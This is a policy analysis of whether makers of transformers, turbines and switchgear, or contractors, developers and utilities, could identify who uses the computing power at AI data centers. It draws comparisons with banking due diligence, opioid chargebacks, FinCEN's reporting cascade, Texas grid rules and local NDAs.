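FATF is stricter about payable-through accounts, where the Kenyan bank's customers can use the New York account directly. The New York bank must then satisfy itself that the Kenyan bank has checked those customers and can provide information about them on request. A substation built for a single campus is similar because only one customer uses it and the utility knows who that customer is. A manufacturer could reasonably ask for that customer's name, but not for the names of everyone on a network that serves a town.

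The account closures also suggest what might happen if the duty on manufacturers is too heavy. A turbine maker with a three-year queue can easily replace a customer it turns away, so it might keep the hyperscalers and refuse small developers whose tenants are hard to identify, even when those developers have nothing to hide.

### Opioid sales beyond the distributor

In July 2017 Mallinckrodt, one of the largest makers of the generic opioid painkiller oxycodone, agreed to pay $35 million to settle US government allegations that it had failed to report suspicious opioid orders and had kept inadequate records. The company sold to distributors, which sold to pharmacies, so the pharmacies were its customers' customers. Mallinckrodt agreed to use chargeback data to monitor the distributors' sales to pharmacies and to report suspicious ones to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

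Chargebacks arise from discounts. Suppose a distributor buys a bottle of pills from the manufacturer at the list price of $100, but a pharmacy has negotiated a price of $80 with the manufacturer. The distributor sells the bottle to the pharmacy for $80 and claims the other $20, plus any agreed fee, from the manufacturer as a chargeback. To get paid, the distributor reports which pharmacy bought the bottle and when, which gives the manufacturer a record of a sale it took no part in.

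These data have gaps. A sale without a discount produces no claim, and the record doesn't extend past the pharmacy to the patient. Each manufacturer also sees only its own sales, so a pharmacy that splits its orders among five makers may look normal to each of them. In 2018 Congress told the Drug Enforcement Administration to share combined figures with manufacturers and distributors, which makes such a pharmacy easier to spot. The Mallinckrodt agreement bound only one company.

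A manufacturer of circuit breakers or cable may approve a special price for a project, and the wholesaler claims the discount back from the manufacturer after the sale. The claim often identifies the contractor or the job. The manufacturer might therefore notice that many of its breakers were going to the same data center campus, but it would not learn who will use the computing power there.

Large transformers and turbines don't normally go through a wholesaler, so their sales produce no such claims. A utility that installs a transformer doesn't resell it either, and the manufacturer gets no record of the electricity the utility later sells. The nearest equivalents are the commissioning, warranty and service records that the manufacturer keeps for its own financial reasons, and these seldom identify the tenant.

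Order size is also less revealing for power equipment than for opioids. If a small-town pharmacy orders a million oxycodone pills, the number alone is suspicious. A large transformer order shows that somebody needs a lot of electricity, but most companies with that need are doing nothing wrong.

### Ownership registers and leases

A company's ownership can be hard to trace even when the law requires a seller to investigate it. RegAlert's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) summarises the rule for American banks, which defines a beneficial owner as an individual who holds at least 25% of a company's equity or has significant responsibility for controlling it.

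Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to collect similar information in a central register at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but could leave out owners who were US persons. FinCEN said it intended to issue a final rule. As long as the exemption stands, Laidley and Beignet don't have to report their owners, because both were formed in Delaware.

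The original register would not have helped an equipment maker much either. FinCEN could open it to law enforcement and, with the customer's consent, to banks, but not to manufacturers or the public. The law also exempted wholly owned subsidiaries of listed companies. Laidley would probably have qualified for that exemption while Meta owned it, and so would J5, the company behind the Piqua project, if it belongs to Meta. The register was meant to expose anonymous shell companies, but a supplier can find it just as hard to tell who owns a subsidiary of a well-known company.

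The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies on BIS's lists. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes this as a departure from BIS's longstanding policy of restricting only the listed companies.

The rule required an exporter that knew a foreign party had a listed owner to determine the size of that owner's stake. If the exporter couldn't, it needed a licence where the restrictions on that owner required one, unless an exception applied. BIS suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

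A simpler ownership test is still in force for AI chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to sell these chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company is located. An exporter therefore has to check more than the delivery address.

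None of these ownership tests would reliably identify a tenant, because leasing a building doesn't make the tenant an owner. A complete record of Beacon Point's owners would show Hut 8 and its investors, just as an ownership check on Hyperion now shows mainly Blue Owl's funds.

A register of leases would be more useful. In England and Wales, for example, companies generally have to register leases of more than seven years, which would include a 15-year lease like the one at Beacon Point. But if a cloud company leased the building, the register would name the cloud company, not the AI company that rents its chips.

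Ownership information becomes useful once somebody has supplied the tenant's name. If the tenant is a special-purpose company, a good register could show who owns it. With an accessible register that listed parent companies, someone could have checked in minutes whether J5 belongs to Meta.

### When look-through works

| Type of sale or service | What the seller must know about the party behind its customer | What excuses it for not knowing |
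|---|---|---|
| Power equipment sold within the United States | Nothing about the compute end user | It has no duty to ask |
| Power equipment for export | Who will receive and use the equipment, if it sees a red flag | The absence of red flags |
| Goods sold to a foreign distributor (shipment record) | The distributor's customers, if it can find out | The distributor's refusal to name them |
| H200-class chips for China | The names of certain remote users | Nothing, if it wants case-by-case review |
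| AI chips for a foreign data center | Whether the site will provide significant computing power to companies from certain countries | A lack of "knowledge", unless it ignored a red flag |
| Correspondent banking | Usually nothing about individual customers, unless a payment looks unusual | The other bank's own duty to check them |
| Mallinckrodt's opioids | Which pharmacies appear to be buying suspicious amounts | A sale that produced no chargeback data |

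Sellers can find out who is beyond their customer when a company they deal with already knows and would lose something by not telling them. A drug distributor that doesn't identify the pharmacy can't collect its $20. A data center in China that won't list its remote users makes it much harder for its supplier to get a licence. Both companies need this information for their own business, and the seller doesn't have to investigate strangers.

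Some buyers of power equipment are in a similar position. An on-site power seller like Frontier can ask its customers who the tenant is, and a developer that has already signed a lease knows. If the manufacturer could not ship without the tenant's name, either would have a strong reason to provide it, because a new place in the queue might mean a wait of several years. A utility that orders transformers for unspecified substations has no tenant to name, even if it faces the same delay.

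The rule would also have to define which party sellers must identify. If a regulator copied BIS's definition of an end user into a reporting duty for transformers, sellers would name utilities, and those answers could all be correct. The regulator would instead need to ask who will run AI workloads at the site and accept "not yet known" as an answer. Sellers would leave fewer blanks if asked at shipment rather than at the time of the order.

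The number of transactions also matters. BIS can examine individual chip sales to China because it expects few applications, but a single Hitachi Energy agreement covers more than 20,000 transformers. Setting a minimum size, or limiting the rule to equipment for a dedicated data center site, would exclude most of these transformers. The duty would then be closer to FATF's treatment of payable-through accounts than to a check on every customer of every utility.

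Export rules also give the seller something definite to look for, such as a forbidden destination or a parent company in China. A duty to find out who uses the computing power at an ordinary American data center would give the manufacturer nothing similar to check for, because any AI company could be an acceptable answer. The manufacturer would therefore have little reason to doubt a false name from the buyer.

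Even a correct name can become outdated when the tenant changes. The November chip rule can require a new licence for a new customer, but it applies to parties that hold or transfer the chips. A transformer maker would usually not hear about a new lease, so whoever signs the lease would have to report it.

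## Could contractors and developers carry the duty instead?

The contractor that buys switchgear for an AI campus has usually dealt with the project's owner, and the developer of the campus negotiates the lease with the tenant. Both are closer to the compute end user than the manufacturer is, so a government might prefer to put the duty on them. But contractors and developers know different things. If a regulator asks who the end user is, the contractor can often name only the owner, which may be a special-purpose company that leases the campus to the tenant.

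### What each party knows, and when

An EPC contractor learns a lot about the electrical load because it may have to guarantee that the power stays on. Perkins Coie's *Data Centers and Adjacent Generation*, a law firm's guide to on-site power plants, says nearly every deal raises questions about uptime, power quality and the "critical windows" that matter most to the data center. Kolton advises the parties to define these windows early. The tenant's engineers may well have supplied the answers, but the contractor can design the plant without learning who the tenant is.

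Contractors also check whether a project is likely to go ahead. According to Construction Owners' *Data Center Projects Face Rising Delays*, they increasingly favour data centers that have already secured their power. Crowell & Moring's *Managing Data Center Power Issues Public Pushback* explains that a construction contract can require a grid connection before the contractor is ordered to begin full work. A contractor may therefore have a record of the utility's commitment but no information about the lease.

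A contractor that works for a utility is even further from the tenant. Power Magazine's *The EPC Partnership Paradigm* describes the $1.2 billion gas plant that Entergy Mississippi is adding at Vicksburg to replace units about 50 years old. TSL Power Partners, a joint venture of two engineering and construction firms, will build it with Mitsubishi Power. Amazon is one of the utility's large customers in the state, but the plant will not serve Amazon alone. If TSL had to name the end user, it could name only Entergy Mississippi.

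On-site power providers are in a better position because they negotiate with a site's developer or tenant. Power Magazine reports that VoltaGrid has partnerships with the developer Vantage Data Centers and with hyperscalers such as Oracle, so it can probably name both the developer and the tenant at some sites. Knowing the tenant may not be enough to identify who uses the compute, though. At Abilene, Oracle is the tenant, but OpenAI uses the computing power.

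The table shows what each party usually knows when the owner hires a contractor for a site that a developer will lease out. The entries are judgements. "Energisation" is when the equipment first carries power. The first lease can be signed at any point, even before the construction contract.

| Party | At contract | At design | At delivery | At energisation | At first lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
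| EPC contractor | The project owner and the site | The size and behaviour of the load | Which building receives each unit | Whether the system works as designed | Nothing, unless the developer mentions it |
| Electrical subcontractor | The main contractor and the site | Its own part of the drawings | Which room receives each unit | What its crew sees during tests | Nothing |
| Developer | Its plans, and any tenant it is negotiating with | The tenant's requirements, if it has one | Whether a tenant has signed | When the tenant can start using the building | The tenant's name, capacity and lease term |
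| On-site power provider | The buyer of the power, and often whoever guarantees payment | The load it has to follow | Where its machines stand | How much power the site draws | The new tenant, if the power contract has to change |

The contractor knows the most about the load, and the developer knows the most about the tenant. The electrical subcontractor knows the least about both, but it is sometimes the buyer of record for switchgear.

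### One order for switchgear

A regulator could use what contractors and developers know in at least four ways. It could require a signed end-use statement for the supplier, a report from the contractor, a report from the highest-ranked party in a cascade, or a filing that the developer must keep up to date.

A hypothetical order shows how they differ. Suppose a developer sets up a project company for a new data center, and that company's contractor orders switchgear in January 2027. In June the developer leases the building to a cloud company, which will rent its chips to an AI company. The switchgear ships in November, after the average wait of about 44 weeks. In 2033 the cloud company leaves and another tenant moves in.

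### A signed statement for the supplier

Under this design, the manufacturer can't accept the order until the contractor has signed a statement of what the switchgear is for, where it will go and who will use the computing power. In January the contractor can truthfully give the address and the project company, and write "no tenant yet". If the manufacturer has to ask again before shipping, the contractor has to ask the developer, which by then knows the answer but may have promised the cloud company not to share it.

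US defence contracts offer a precedent for passing a duty through several layers of companies. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (DFARS 252.204-7012, 2024), a standard clause, requires contractors to protect certain sensitive but unclassified information and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A contractor must copy the clause into every subcontract that involves such information or operationally critical support, and may change only the names of the parties. Because this requirement is part of the clause, each subcontractor must copy it in turn, so the Pentagon can bind a company four contracts away without knowing that it exists.

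This flow-down works because each company imposes the clause on a company it pays. An end-use statement for a switchgear maker would have to work in the opposite direction, because the maker is at the bottom of the chain and the tenant is beyond its customer. The maker would have to impose terms on the contractor that pays it, and the contractor would have to do the same to the developer. A flow-down clause would more naturally start with the developer, which could put the required information in the construction contract. The contractor would then copy it into each purchase order.

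Part of the defence clause could also help with confidential tenants. A subcontractor that suffers a cyber incident reports it directly to the Pentagon, which automatically assigns the report a number. The clause requires the subcontractor to give the company above it that number, but not the report. Similarly, a developer could file the tenant's name with a regulator and receive a number, which the contractor and the manufacturer would record without learning the name. An official who saw the manufacturer's records could use the number to look up the tenant.

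Compliance with the defence clause is harder to judge. The contractor must decide whether a subcontractor's work involves protected information, consulting the government if necessary. The Pentagon had planned to require outside security assessments on many more contracts from November 2026. In July it suspended that step and told contracting officers to remove or revise the requirements in new and existing contracts, according to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). The security standard still applies, and buyers can ask contractors to assess themselves. If the Pentagon finds independent checking hard to introduce even though it pays for the work, a switchgear maker is unlikely to do much to check its customers' statements.

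### A contractor's report to a regulator

The contractor could instead report directly to the regulator. One report could cover the switchgear, generators and chillers, even if they came from a dozen manufacturers in several countries. In the example, the regulator would learn in January that a data center was being built at a particular address for the project company. It would learn about the cloud company in June only if the rule required a second report and the developer was willing to share the name.

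Britain requires a similar notification for safety reasons. Under *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* (CDM 2015), the Health and Safety Executive must receive a notice before building starts if the work will last longer than 30 working days with more than 20 people on site at once, or if it will exceed 500 person-days. Twenty-five people working for 21 days would exceed the second threshold, so practically every large data center qualifies.

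The notice gives the site's address, a brief description of the project, and contact details for the client, the principal designer and the principal contractor. It also lists the other contractors already on the job and includes a declaration signed by or on behalf of the client. Most of this would help an official looking for data centers.

However, the client has to send it, not the contractor. Blake Morgan's *CDM 2015 update for the public sector* notes that this was previously the job of a "CDM co-ordinator" appointed by the client. A contractor normally takes it over only when the client is a householder. For a data center, the client would usually be the developer or its project company.

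Even so, the client's name may not reveal much. CDM 2015 defines a client as "any person for whom a project is carried out". In the example, that is the project company, and the notice has no line for a future tenant. A tenant that helped to commission the building might count as a second client, but the clients can agree in writing to treat one of them as the only client. The others still keep certain duties (Tribich 2020, *Who is the client?*), mainly to cooperate and to share information they hold, so a tenant could legally stay off the notice.

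A tenant could be named in a notice to the regulator if it commissions its own building work. CDM 2015 counts fitting out a building as construction work, along with installing electrical or computer services that are normally fixed to it. If a cloud company takes an empty hall and hires its own contractor to install the cabling and cooling pipes, it is the client for that project and, if the work is large enough, has to notify the regulator before it begins. The notice would identify the tenant without anyone asking about a lease, probably some months before the chips were running. It would not name the AI company that later rents the chips.

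The client also has to display the notice in the site office, where any worker on the project can read it. People who know the project, including a manufacturer's crew installing a transformer, could then notice a wrong name. This requirement does not show how often clients file late, carelessly or not at all.

### A reporting cascade

In a reporting cascade, the law ranks the parties that might be involved in a transaction, and the highest-ranked one present must file the report. The US Treasury's FinCEN designed a cascade for home sales to companies and trusts when no regulated lender provides a mortgage. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulations for Residential Real Estate Transfers* (2024) explains that the cascade was meant to limit the burden on the professionals involved while avoiding reporting gaps and incentives for evasion.

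The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of residential real property transfers* (2025), gives this order:

1. the closing or settlement agent named on the closing statement
2. whoever prepares that statement
3. whoever files the deed with the public records office
4. the insurer of the buyer's title to the property
5. whoever pays out the largest share of the money
6. whoever evaluates the title
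7. whoever prepares the deed

Under the American rule, only one party files the report. That party can pass the task to another on the list by written agreement, with a separate agreement for each sale. The agreement changes who files but not what they report. Under CDM 2015, an agreement between clients can change whose name appears on the notice. A rule for data centers would do better to copy the American version.

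The filer may rely on information from others unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on that information. Someone on the buyer's side must also certify in writing the identities of the people behind the buyer.

FinCEN also relaxed its test for vacant land. The draft covered land that was zoned for homes or had a building permit, but commenters who would have to file objected that finding out about zoning could take weeks. The final notice, FinCEN (2024), instead covers land where the buyer intends to build a home, and lets the filer rely on the buyer's answer. A contractor could similarly rely on the developer's written statement that a building will house AI chips, since the contractor can't verify this while the site is an empty field.

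A cascade for data center equipment might assign the duty first to the landlord that has signed a lease, then to the site's owner, the on-site power provider, the EPC contractor and the manufacturer. In the example, the project company would file because it would be both owner and landlord. A report due at shipment would name the cloud company, while one due at the time of the order would show that the building had no tenant.

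FinCEN does not require a report when nobody on its list takes part in the sale. A cascade for equipment could avoid this gap because every transformer has a manufacturer. *Breaking Down the FinCEN Anti-Money Laundering Rule*, from the title insurers' trade association ALTA, says each potential filer must find out whether another party ranks above it. The manufacturer would have to do the same. That is easier than finding out who will use the computing power, especially if the higher-ranked party can show a filing number.

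The comparison is weaker for developers, who are at the top of the list. FinCEN's filers are professionals who handle the sale, and even some of them complained that reporting threatened their position as neutral third parties. A developer is a party to the lease and may have promised to keep the tenant's name secret. A bank that lends against the lease would be more like a closing agent, but not every project has such a lender.

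FinCEN's rule is also not in force. It took effect on 1 March 2026, three months late, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck it down nationwide on 19 March. FinCEN had based the rule partly on its power to require reports of suspicious transactions. According to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN’s Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide* (2026), the court held that FinCEN could not treat every sale of this kind as suspicious, and that its more general power to require procedures and reports did not authorize the rule either. A federal court in Florida had reached the opposite conclusion.

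FinCEN appealed on 11 May. If it wins, nobody will have to go back and report sales made while the order was in force, as Adams and Reese's *Notice of Appeal Filed Following Vacatur of FinCEN Residential Real Estate Transfers* (2026) explains. FinCEN argued in its August brief that the judge had misapplied his own reading of the statute, MLex's *US judge 'misapplied' statutory interpretation in real estate rule, FinCEN says* (2026) reported.

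The Texas court objected to FinCEN's legal authority, not to the idea of a cascade. But a similar duty for data centers would be safer under a new statute than under an existing law about suspicious sales. Ordering switchgear is not suspicious, so the court's reasoning would work against a regulator that relied on such a law.

The rule lasted only 18 days, too short to reveal much about compliance. Texas Scorecard's *Court Strikes Down Federal Rule Mandating Spying on Non-Financed Home Transfers* reports that Flowers Title Companies, which brought the case, called the requirements burdensome and said they turned title companies into government surveillance agents. MLex's *US real estate rule far less burdensome than anticipated, compliance firm says* reports that a compliance firm later found the costs to be far lower than either the government or the company suing it had estimated. If that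 is right, a cascade may be fairly cheap, but the finding doesn't show that the reports were accurate.

### A duty to report each new tenant

Under the remaining design, the developer files a report when the first heavy equipment is ordered for the site, again when a tenant signs, and whenever the tenant changes. In the example, the developer would report "no tenant yet" in January, the cloud company in June and the new tenant in 2033. The regulator would use the switchgear order mainly to learn that the site exists and that somebody should be filing.

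The developer may have sold the building by 2033. According to McGuireWoods, a law firm, "forward sales" let developers take money out of a data center early while they still bear the construction risk. Investors also increasingly finance the power equipment separately from the building, so a site may have two owners, only one of whom signed the lease. The duty would therefore have to pass to each new landlord, rather than stay with the developer or fall on "the owner".

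CDM 2015 deals with a similar handover. The client must keep a safety file for the building, and if it sells its interest, it must give the file to the buyer and make sure the buyer understands what it is for. A seller of a data center could hand over the tenant filings in the same way. The notification duty in CDM 2015 does not help here, since the client updates the notice only while construction continues.

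The table compares what a regulator could learn from each design, assuming everyone answers honestly. The regulator would need access to the manufacturer's files to see an end-use statement.

| Design | When the contractor orders (January 2027) | When the factory ships (November 2027) | When the tenant changes (2033) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use statement | Site and project company | Cloud company, if the developer will share the name | Nothing |
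| Contractor's report | Site and project company | Cloud company, if the rule requires a second report and the developer will share the name | Nothing |
| Reporting cascade | Site and project company | Cloud company, if the report is due at shipment | Nothing, unless somebody orders new equipment |
| Developer's duty to update | Site, project company and "no tenant yet" | Cloud company, on file since June | The new tenant |

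The AI company does not appear in any column. To find it, the regulator could require the tenant to say whether it will use the chips itself or rent them out. If the tenant is a cloud company, the regulator would next have to ask it who rents the chips. A KYC duty for compute providers, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would cover that question.

### Few suppliers, many contractors

The best argument for keeping the duty on suppliers is that there are few of them, at least for turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power make most of the world's large gas turbines, so a regulator could get to know the responsible staff at all three. The manufacturers also keep warranty and service records long after the contractor has left the site.

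Developers also have a strong reason to answer a turbine maker's questions, because turbines are in short supply. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that Mitsubishi Power is sold out through 2028 and that Siemens Energy has a record backlog of 136 billion euros.

Contractors are far more numerous. Power Magazine describes a growing group of small and mid-sized firms competing to build power plants quickly. One of them, New APR Energy, advertises mobile turbines for data centers within 30 to 90 days. FinCEN's rule gave filers until the end of the following month or 30 days after closing, whichever was later, so they could have as long as two months. Under the same deadline, a contractor's report could arrive after the turbines were already running.

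It can also be unclear which contractor should report. Under construction management, the owner holds the main purchase contracts, and Bracewell (2026), another law firm, warns that this arrangement has no single point of accountability. If the duty fell on whoever signed the purchase order, the owner might have to file a report for the generators, the main contractor for the switchgear, and a cooling subcontractor for the chillers. The three reports could describe the same building differently, and the subcontractor might be able to name only the main contractor.

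Special-purpose owners make the contractor's answers even less useful. A contractor could accurately report that it was building for Laidley but be unable to look up the parent company, because it has no access to the Corporate Transparency Act's register. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the US Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges to that law, but this does not restore what the Treasury cut from the register. A contractor that wants a parent company to guarantee payment will learn the parent's name, as Entergy did with Meta. However, that only identifies the owner's parent, and the tenant may be an unrelated company.

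Contractors might also refuse the work or charge more for it. *Rising Uncertainty and Shifting Risks* (Hakim, Rahman and Hunt, 2026) found that leading EPC contractors in the Gulf states can now choose among projects, particularly in specialised fields such as AI data centers. They are demanding less liability, more control over their suppliers and, on urgent projects, contracts under which the owner bears the full cost. These contractors are unlikely to accept liability if a tenant's name they got from someone else turns out to be wrong.

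The same bargaining power could also help a contractor get answers. A developer that has struggled to find a contractor will probably answer its questions if the contractor can't legally start work without the information. The contractor can reasonably be asked to obtain the answer and pass it on without vouching for it. FinCEN's reliance rule would allow roughly that.

A duty on the developer would cost less overall because the developer would have less to find out. If a contractor places 60 orders with 20 manufacturers for one campus, requiring a statement for each order would produce 60 forms about the same campus. The developer could file once and update the filing when it signs a lease. There are also many developers, and some might not file, but a developer can't get a large data center running without heavy equipment.

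The manufacturer could therefore help enforce a duty on the developer. The regulator would give each filing a number, as the Pentagon does with incident reports, and the manufacturer would not ship heavy equipment to a data center site without one. The manufacturer's staff would check that the number was valid and matched the delivery address. They would not have to ask about the tenant or judge whether the developer's answer was plausible.

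The contractor would only have to copy the number into its purchase orders, which even a contractor with plenty of other work might accept. Construction contracts already make the start of work depend on a grid connection, so the number could be one more condition for the developer to meet.

This would work for the switchgear in the example because the order is for one building with one landlord. But when a utility buys a transformer for its whole network, no developer would have filed anything, so the manufacturer would have to ship without a number or the utility would need its own reporting duty.

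## Do utilities and public authorities know who is behind the load?

A utility that orders transformers years ahead may not know which customers they will serve, but it knows by the time it connects a data center. In most of the United States, it then sells the data center its electricity. The utility investigates the customer before it builds, because if the project fails it could be left with a costly substation and nobody to pay for it. A reporting duty on utilities would therefore work better if it applied when they signed up a large customer than when they bought equipment. At sign-up, a utility can easily list the transformers that serve that customer.

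The utility mainly wants to know who will pay. That may be a different company from the one that runs the chips.

### What a seller of electricity asks

AEP Ohio, a sister company of the utility at Beacon Point, has a tariff for new data centers above 25 MW, which the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved in July 2025. These customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up. They must also show they can afford it, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

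Suppose a developer's special-purpose company signs up for 100 MW under these terms. After the ramp-up, it pays for at least 85 MW even in a month when its tenant uses 40 MW. AEP Ohio needs to be confident that someone will still pay in the twelfth year, so it may want a parent company's guarantee, like the one Meta gave for Laidley.

If the developer builds to lease, though, the guarantor may be the developer's parent company. The developer could still name its tenant, because a long lease to a hyperscaler is good evidence that the developer will be able to pay. But these terms would be the same for any tenant, and a developer with strong enough finances may not need to mention the lease.

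The utility also asks for proof of site control, meaning that the customer owns, leases or otherwise has the right to use the land. This can reveal a landlord. The engineers want to know how the load will behave, but they can get that from whoever designed the site. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state. Its survey form (ERCOT, 2025) begins with the GPS coordinates of the load and the name and address of a contact, who could be the developer's engineering consultant. The applicant also picks the type of load from a menu and describes any new technologies and large equipment.

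In much of Texas, separate companies deliver and sell electricity. The delivery company buys the transformer and handles the connection, while the retailer checks whether the customer can pay its monthly bills. Each may therefore have only part of the information that Entergy had about Laidley.

### Which names Texas asks for

Texas has gone further than most states in questioning large electricity customers, mainly because it doubts that many of the proposed data centers will be built. By August 2026, developers had asked to connect about 474 GW of load to ERCOT's grid, more than five times its record peak demand, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the new requests.

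Texas Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), enacted in 2025, required the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set connection standards for new loads of 75 MW or more. One aim of the law was to expose duplicate requests. A version of the bill from the Texas Legislature requires customers to tell the utility if they are making a substantially similar request elsewhere in the state. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the developer may withhold or anonymise competitively sensitive details of the alternative projects. The utility can therefore learn that another site exists without learning everything about it.

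The draft rule that the commission published in March 2026 covered similar requests by the customer's affiliates as well as its own, according to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. Large companies often use several subsidiaries, so Laidley and Evest, the two electricity customers at Hyperion, would have looked unrelated under a rule that covered only the company making the request.

However, a tenant is usually not an affiliate of its landlord. Suppose three unrelated developers each request 300 MW, hoping to win the same AI company as a tenant. All three can truthfully report that they have no similar request, and ERCOT would plan for 900 MW when the AI company needs only 300. Grid planners therefore have a reason to ask for the names of prospective tenants even if they have no interest in regulating AI.

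The commission adopted a softer version of the rule on 18 September 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) highlights two changes: the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power.

ERCOT's checks on its first group of projects, known as Batch Zero, come closest to linking the equipment buyer with the tenant. To join, a company must make formal statements about its project's progress and post security of $50,000 per megawatt ($50 million for a 1,000 MW campus). In a July presentation to the state senate, ERCOT (2026) said it would then ask a sample of these companies for evidence, such as purchase orders for equipment with long lead times, real estate agreements and "agreements with end-users".

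An official with all of these documents could see who had ordered the transformer and who was going to lease the building, while an equipment manufacturer probably wouldn't know both. But ERCOT gave these documents as examples, so a developer without a tenant could presumably show progress in other ways. "End-users" is also as ambiguous here as on an order form, so a lease to a cloud company could satisfy ERCOT without naming the AI company that rents the chips.

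The checks became much broader after 3 August 2026, when the state's governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data center projects. He told the commission and ERCOT to deny a connection to any project that didn't comply. The required information covers water, power, public subsidies and "the ownership and controlling interests in the project". Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* notes that he did not specify how much detail developers had to provide about the corporate structure.

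Pillsbury expects the audit to have two parts. In one, ERCOT would verify projects of roughly 75 MW or more that want to join Batch Zero. ERCOT has put their number at 250 to 300 and their total load at about 200 GW, an average of 670 to 800 MW each. The other part would be a survey on community impacts for computing sites of about 25 MW or more that are not yet drawing power. A planned 100 MW AI campus could be in both, but one already running would not have to answer the survey.

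*Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (Weber, 2026) reported that ERCOT released the survey questions on 18 September. ERCOT also published a guide to its verification questions the same day, and it notes that the binding version is the one in its online portal.

| Requirement | Who has to answer | Names it can produce | Who receives them | Is the tenant included? |
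|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 6 | The customer requesting 75 MW or more | The customer, and some details of its similar requests | The utility; ERCOT can obtain them | Only if the tenant is the customer |
| Draft rule of March 2026 | The same customer | Affiliates with similar requests, and whoever controls the site | The utility | Only if it is the customer or an affiliate, or leases the site |
| Batch Zero verification | The company requesting the connection | Equipment buyers, landlords and "end-users", depending on the documents | ERCOT, through the utility | If the company submits its agreement with the tenant |
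| Governor's audit | Developers of the projects under review | Owners and those who control the project | ERCOT and the commission | Not as a tenant |

The governor's question about ownership has the same weakness as an ownership register, since a complete answer can leave out the tenant.

Abbott's threat to deny connections may at least get more developers to answer. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that only 28 companies responded to an earlier state survey on data centers' cooling, electricity demand and power sources, and that the low response angered some lawmakers. For the audit, ERCOT planned to question more than 300 applicants, all of which are seeking grid connections.

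The commission and ERCOT have also recommended new laws for the coming legislative session. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*, data centers would have to register with both bodies so that the state has accurate information on their water and electricity use. Large data centers would also come under the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, a 2021 law that restricts access to critical infrastructure for companies with certain ties to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Unless lawmakers add tenants, both measures could cover only the data centers' owners.

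### Why the public seldom sees these names

A name that reaches ERCOT doesn't necessarily become public. According to Butler Snow, SB 6 exempts information a utility gives ERCOT about a large project from the state's public-records law, and the commission may not publish competitively sensitive information. A Texas Legislature (2025) draft of the bill applied the same protection to "any customer-specific" information that ERCOT obtained from the utility. On 4 December 2026, KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT was asking developers for permission to release their answers to the audit.

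This confidentiality need not be a problem for a regulator that only wants to know who uses the compute, but it prevents neighbours, journalists and rival developers from correcting a wrong answer. Residents who know that one company's staff regularly visit a site can't point out that the developer named a different company if that name is confidential.

Local officials often promise secrecy before a project reaches a grid operator. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). This count, which the AI Now Institute cites, doesn't show what share of projects had an agreement, since one county may have dozens of data centers.

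Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* describes the NDAs covering a $3.6 billion campus that the developer Applied Digital is building in Rapides Parish, Louisiana. State economic development officials signed in December 2024, and at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal also signed. The agreements used the names "Project Lightning" or "Project Pixel", so a resident who searched public records for Applied Digital might have found nothing. The board approved the deal on 23 April 2026 with little public discussion, and the state announced it in May.

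The head of the board, Ralph Hennessy, said that Applied Digital had required the nondisclosure agreements. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argued that companies would not share their plans without such agreements, and that they allow her agency to bring more people into the talks. She has a point, because Applied Digital might not have told five senators anything without an agreement, but those senators couldn't tell their constituents what they had learned.

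Wes Cummins, chief executive of the publicly traded company Applied Digital, gave a more specific reason for NDAs. News of a large campus could move the company's share price, and an official who bought shares or tipped off a friend could unknowingly break insider trading law. He also said he would love to do without NDAs because secrecy "just feels sneaky to people".

The insider trading argument justifies secrecy until the company announces the project. It doesn't explain why a tenant's name should stay secret for years afterwards, or why a company couldn't give the name to a regulator in confidence. Commercial rivalry better explains long-lasting secrecy, and it is a likely reason the tenant at Beacon Point is anonymous.

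Critics object mostly to the timing and to the imbalance in bargaining power. Shannon McManus, a resident and former sheriff's deputy, said people should have had the information before officials made their decisions. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, said developers control information to gain an advantage. Experts told Michigan Public that NDAs help developers as they go from county to county looking for the best deal. A county that doesn't know what its neighbour offered can't tell whether it is giving away too much.

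West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data center without signing any NDAs. It posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the final contract on its website. The parish president, Kenny Havard, said that an NDA makes sense only if a company will share proprietary information. The project costs nearly three times as much as the one in Rapides Parish, so even a very large deal can be made without an NDA, though one case doesn't show that every company would accept these terms.

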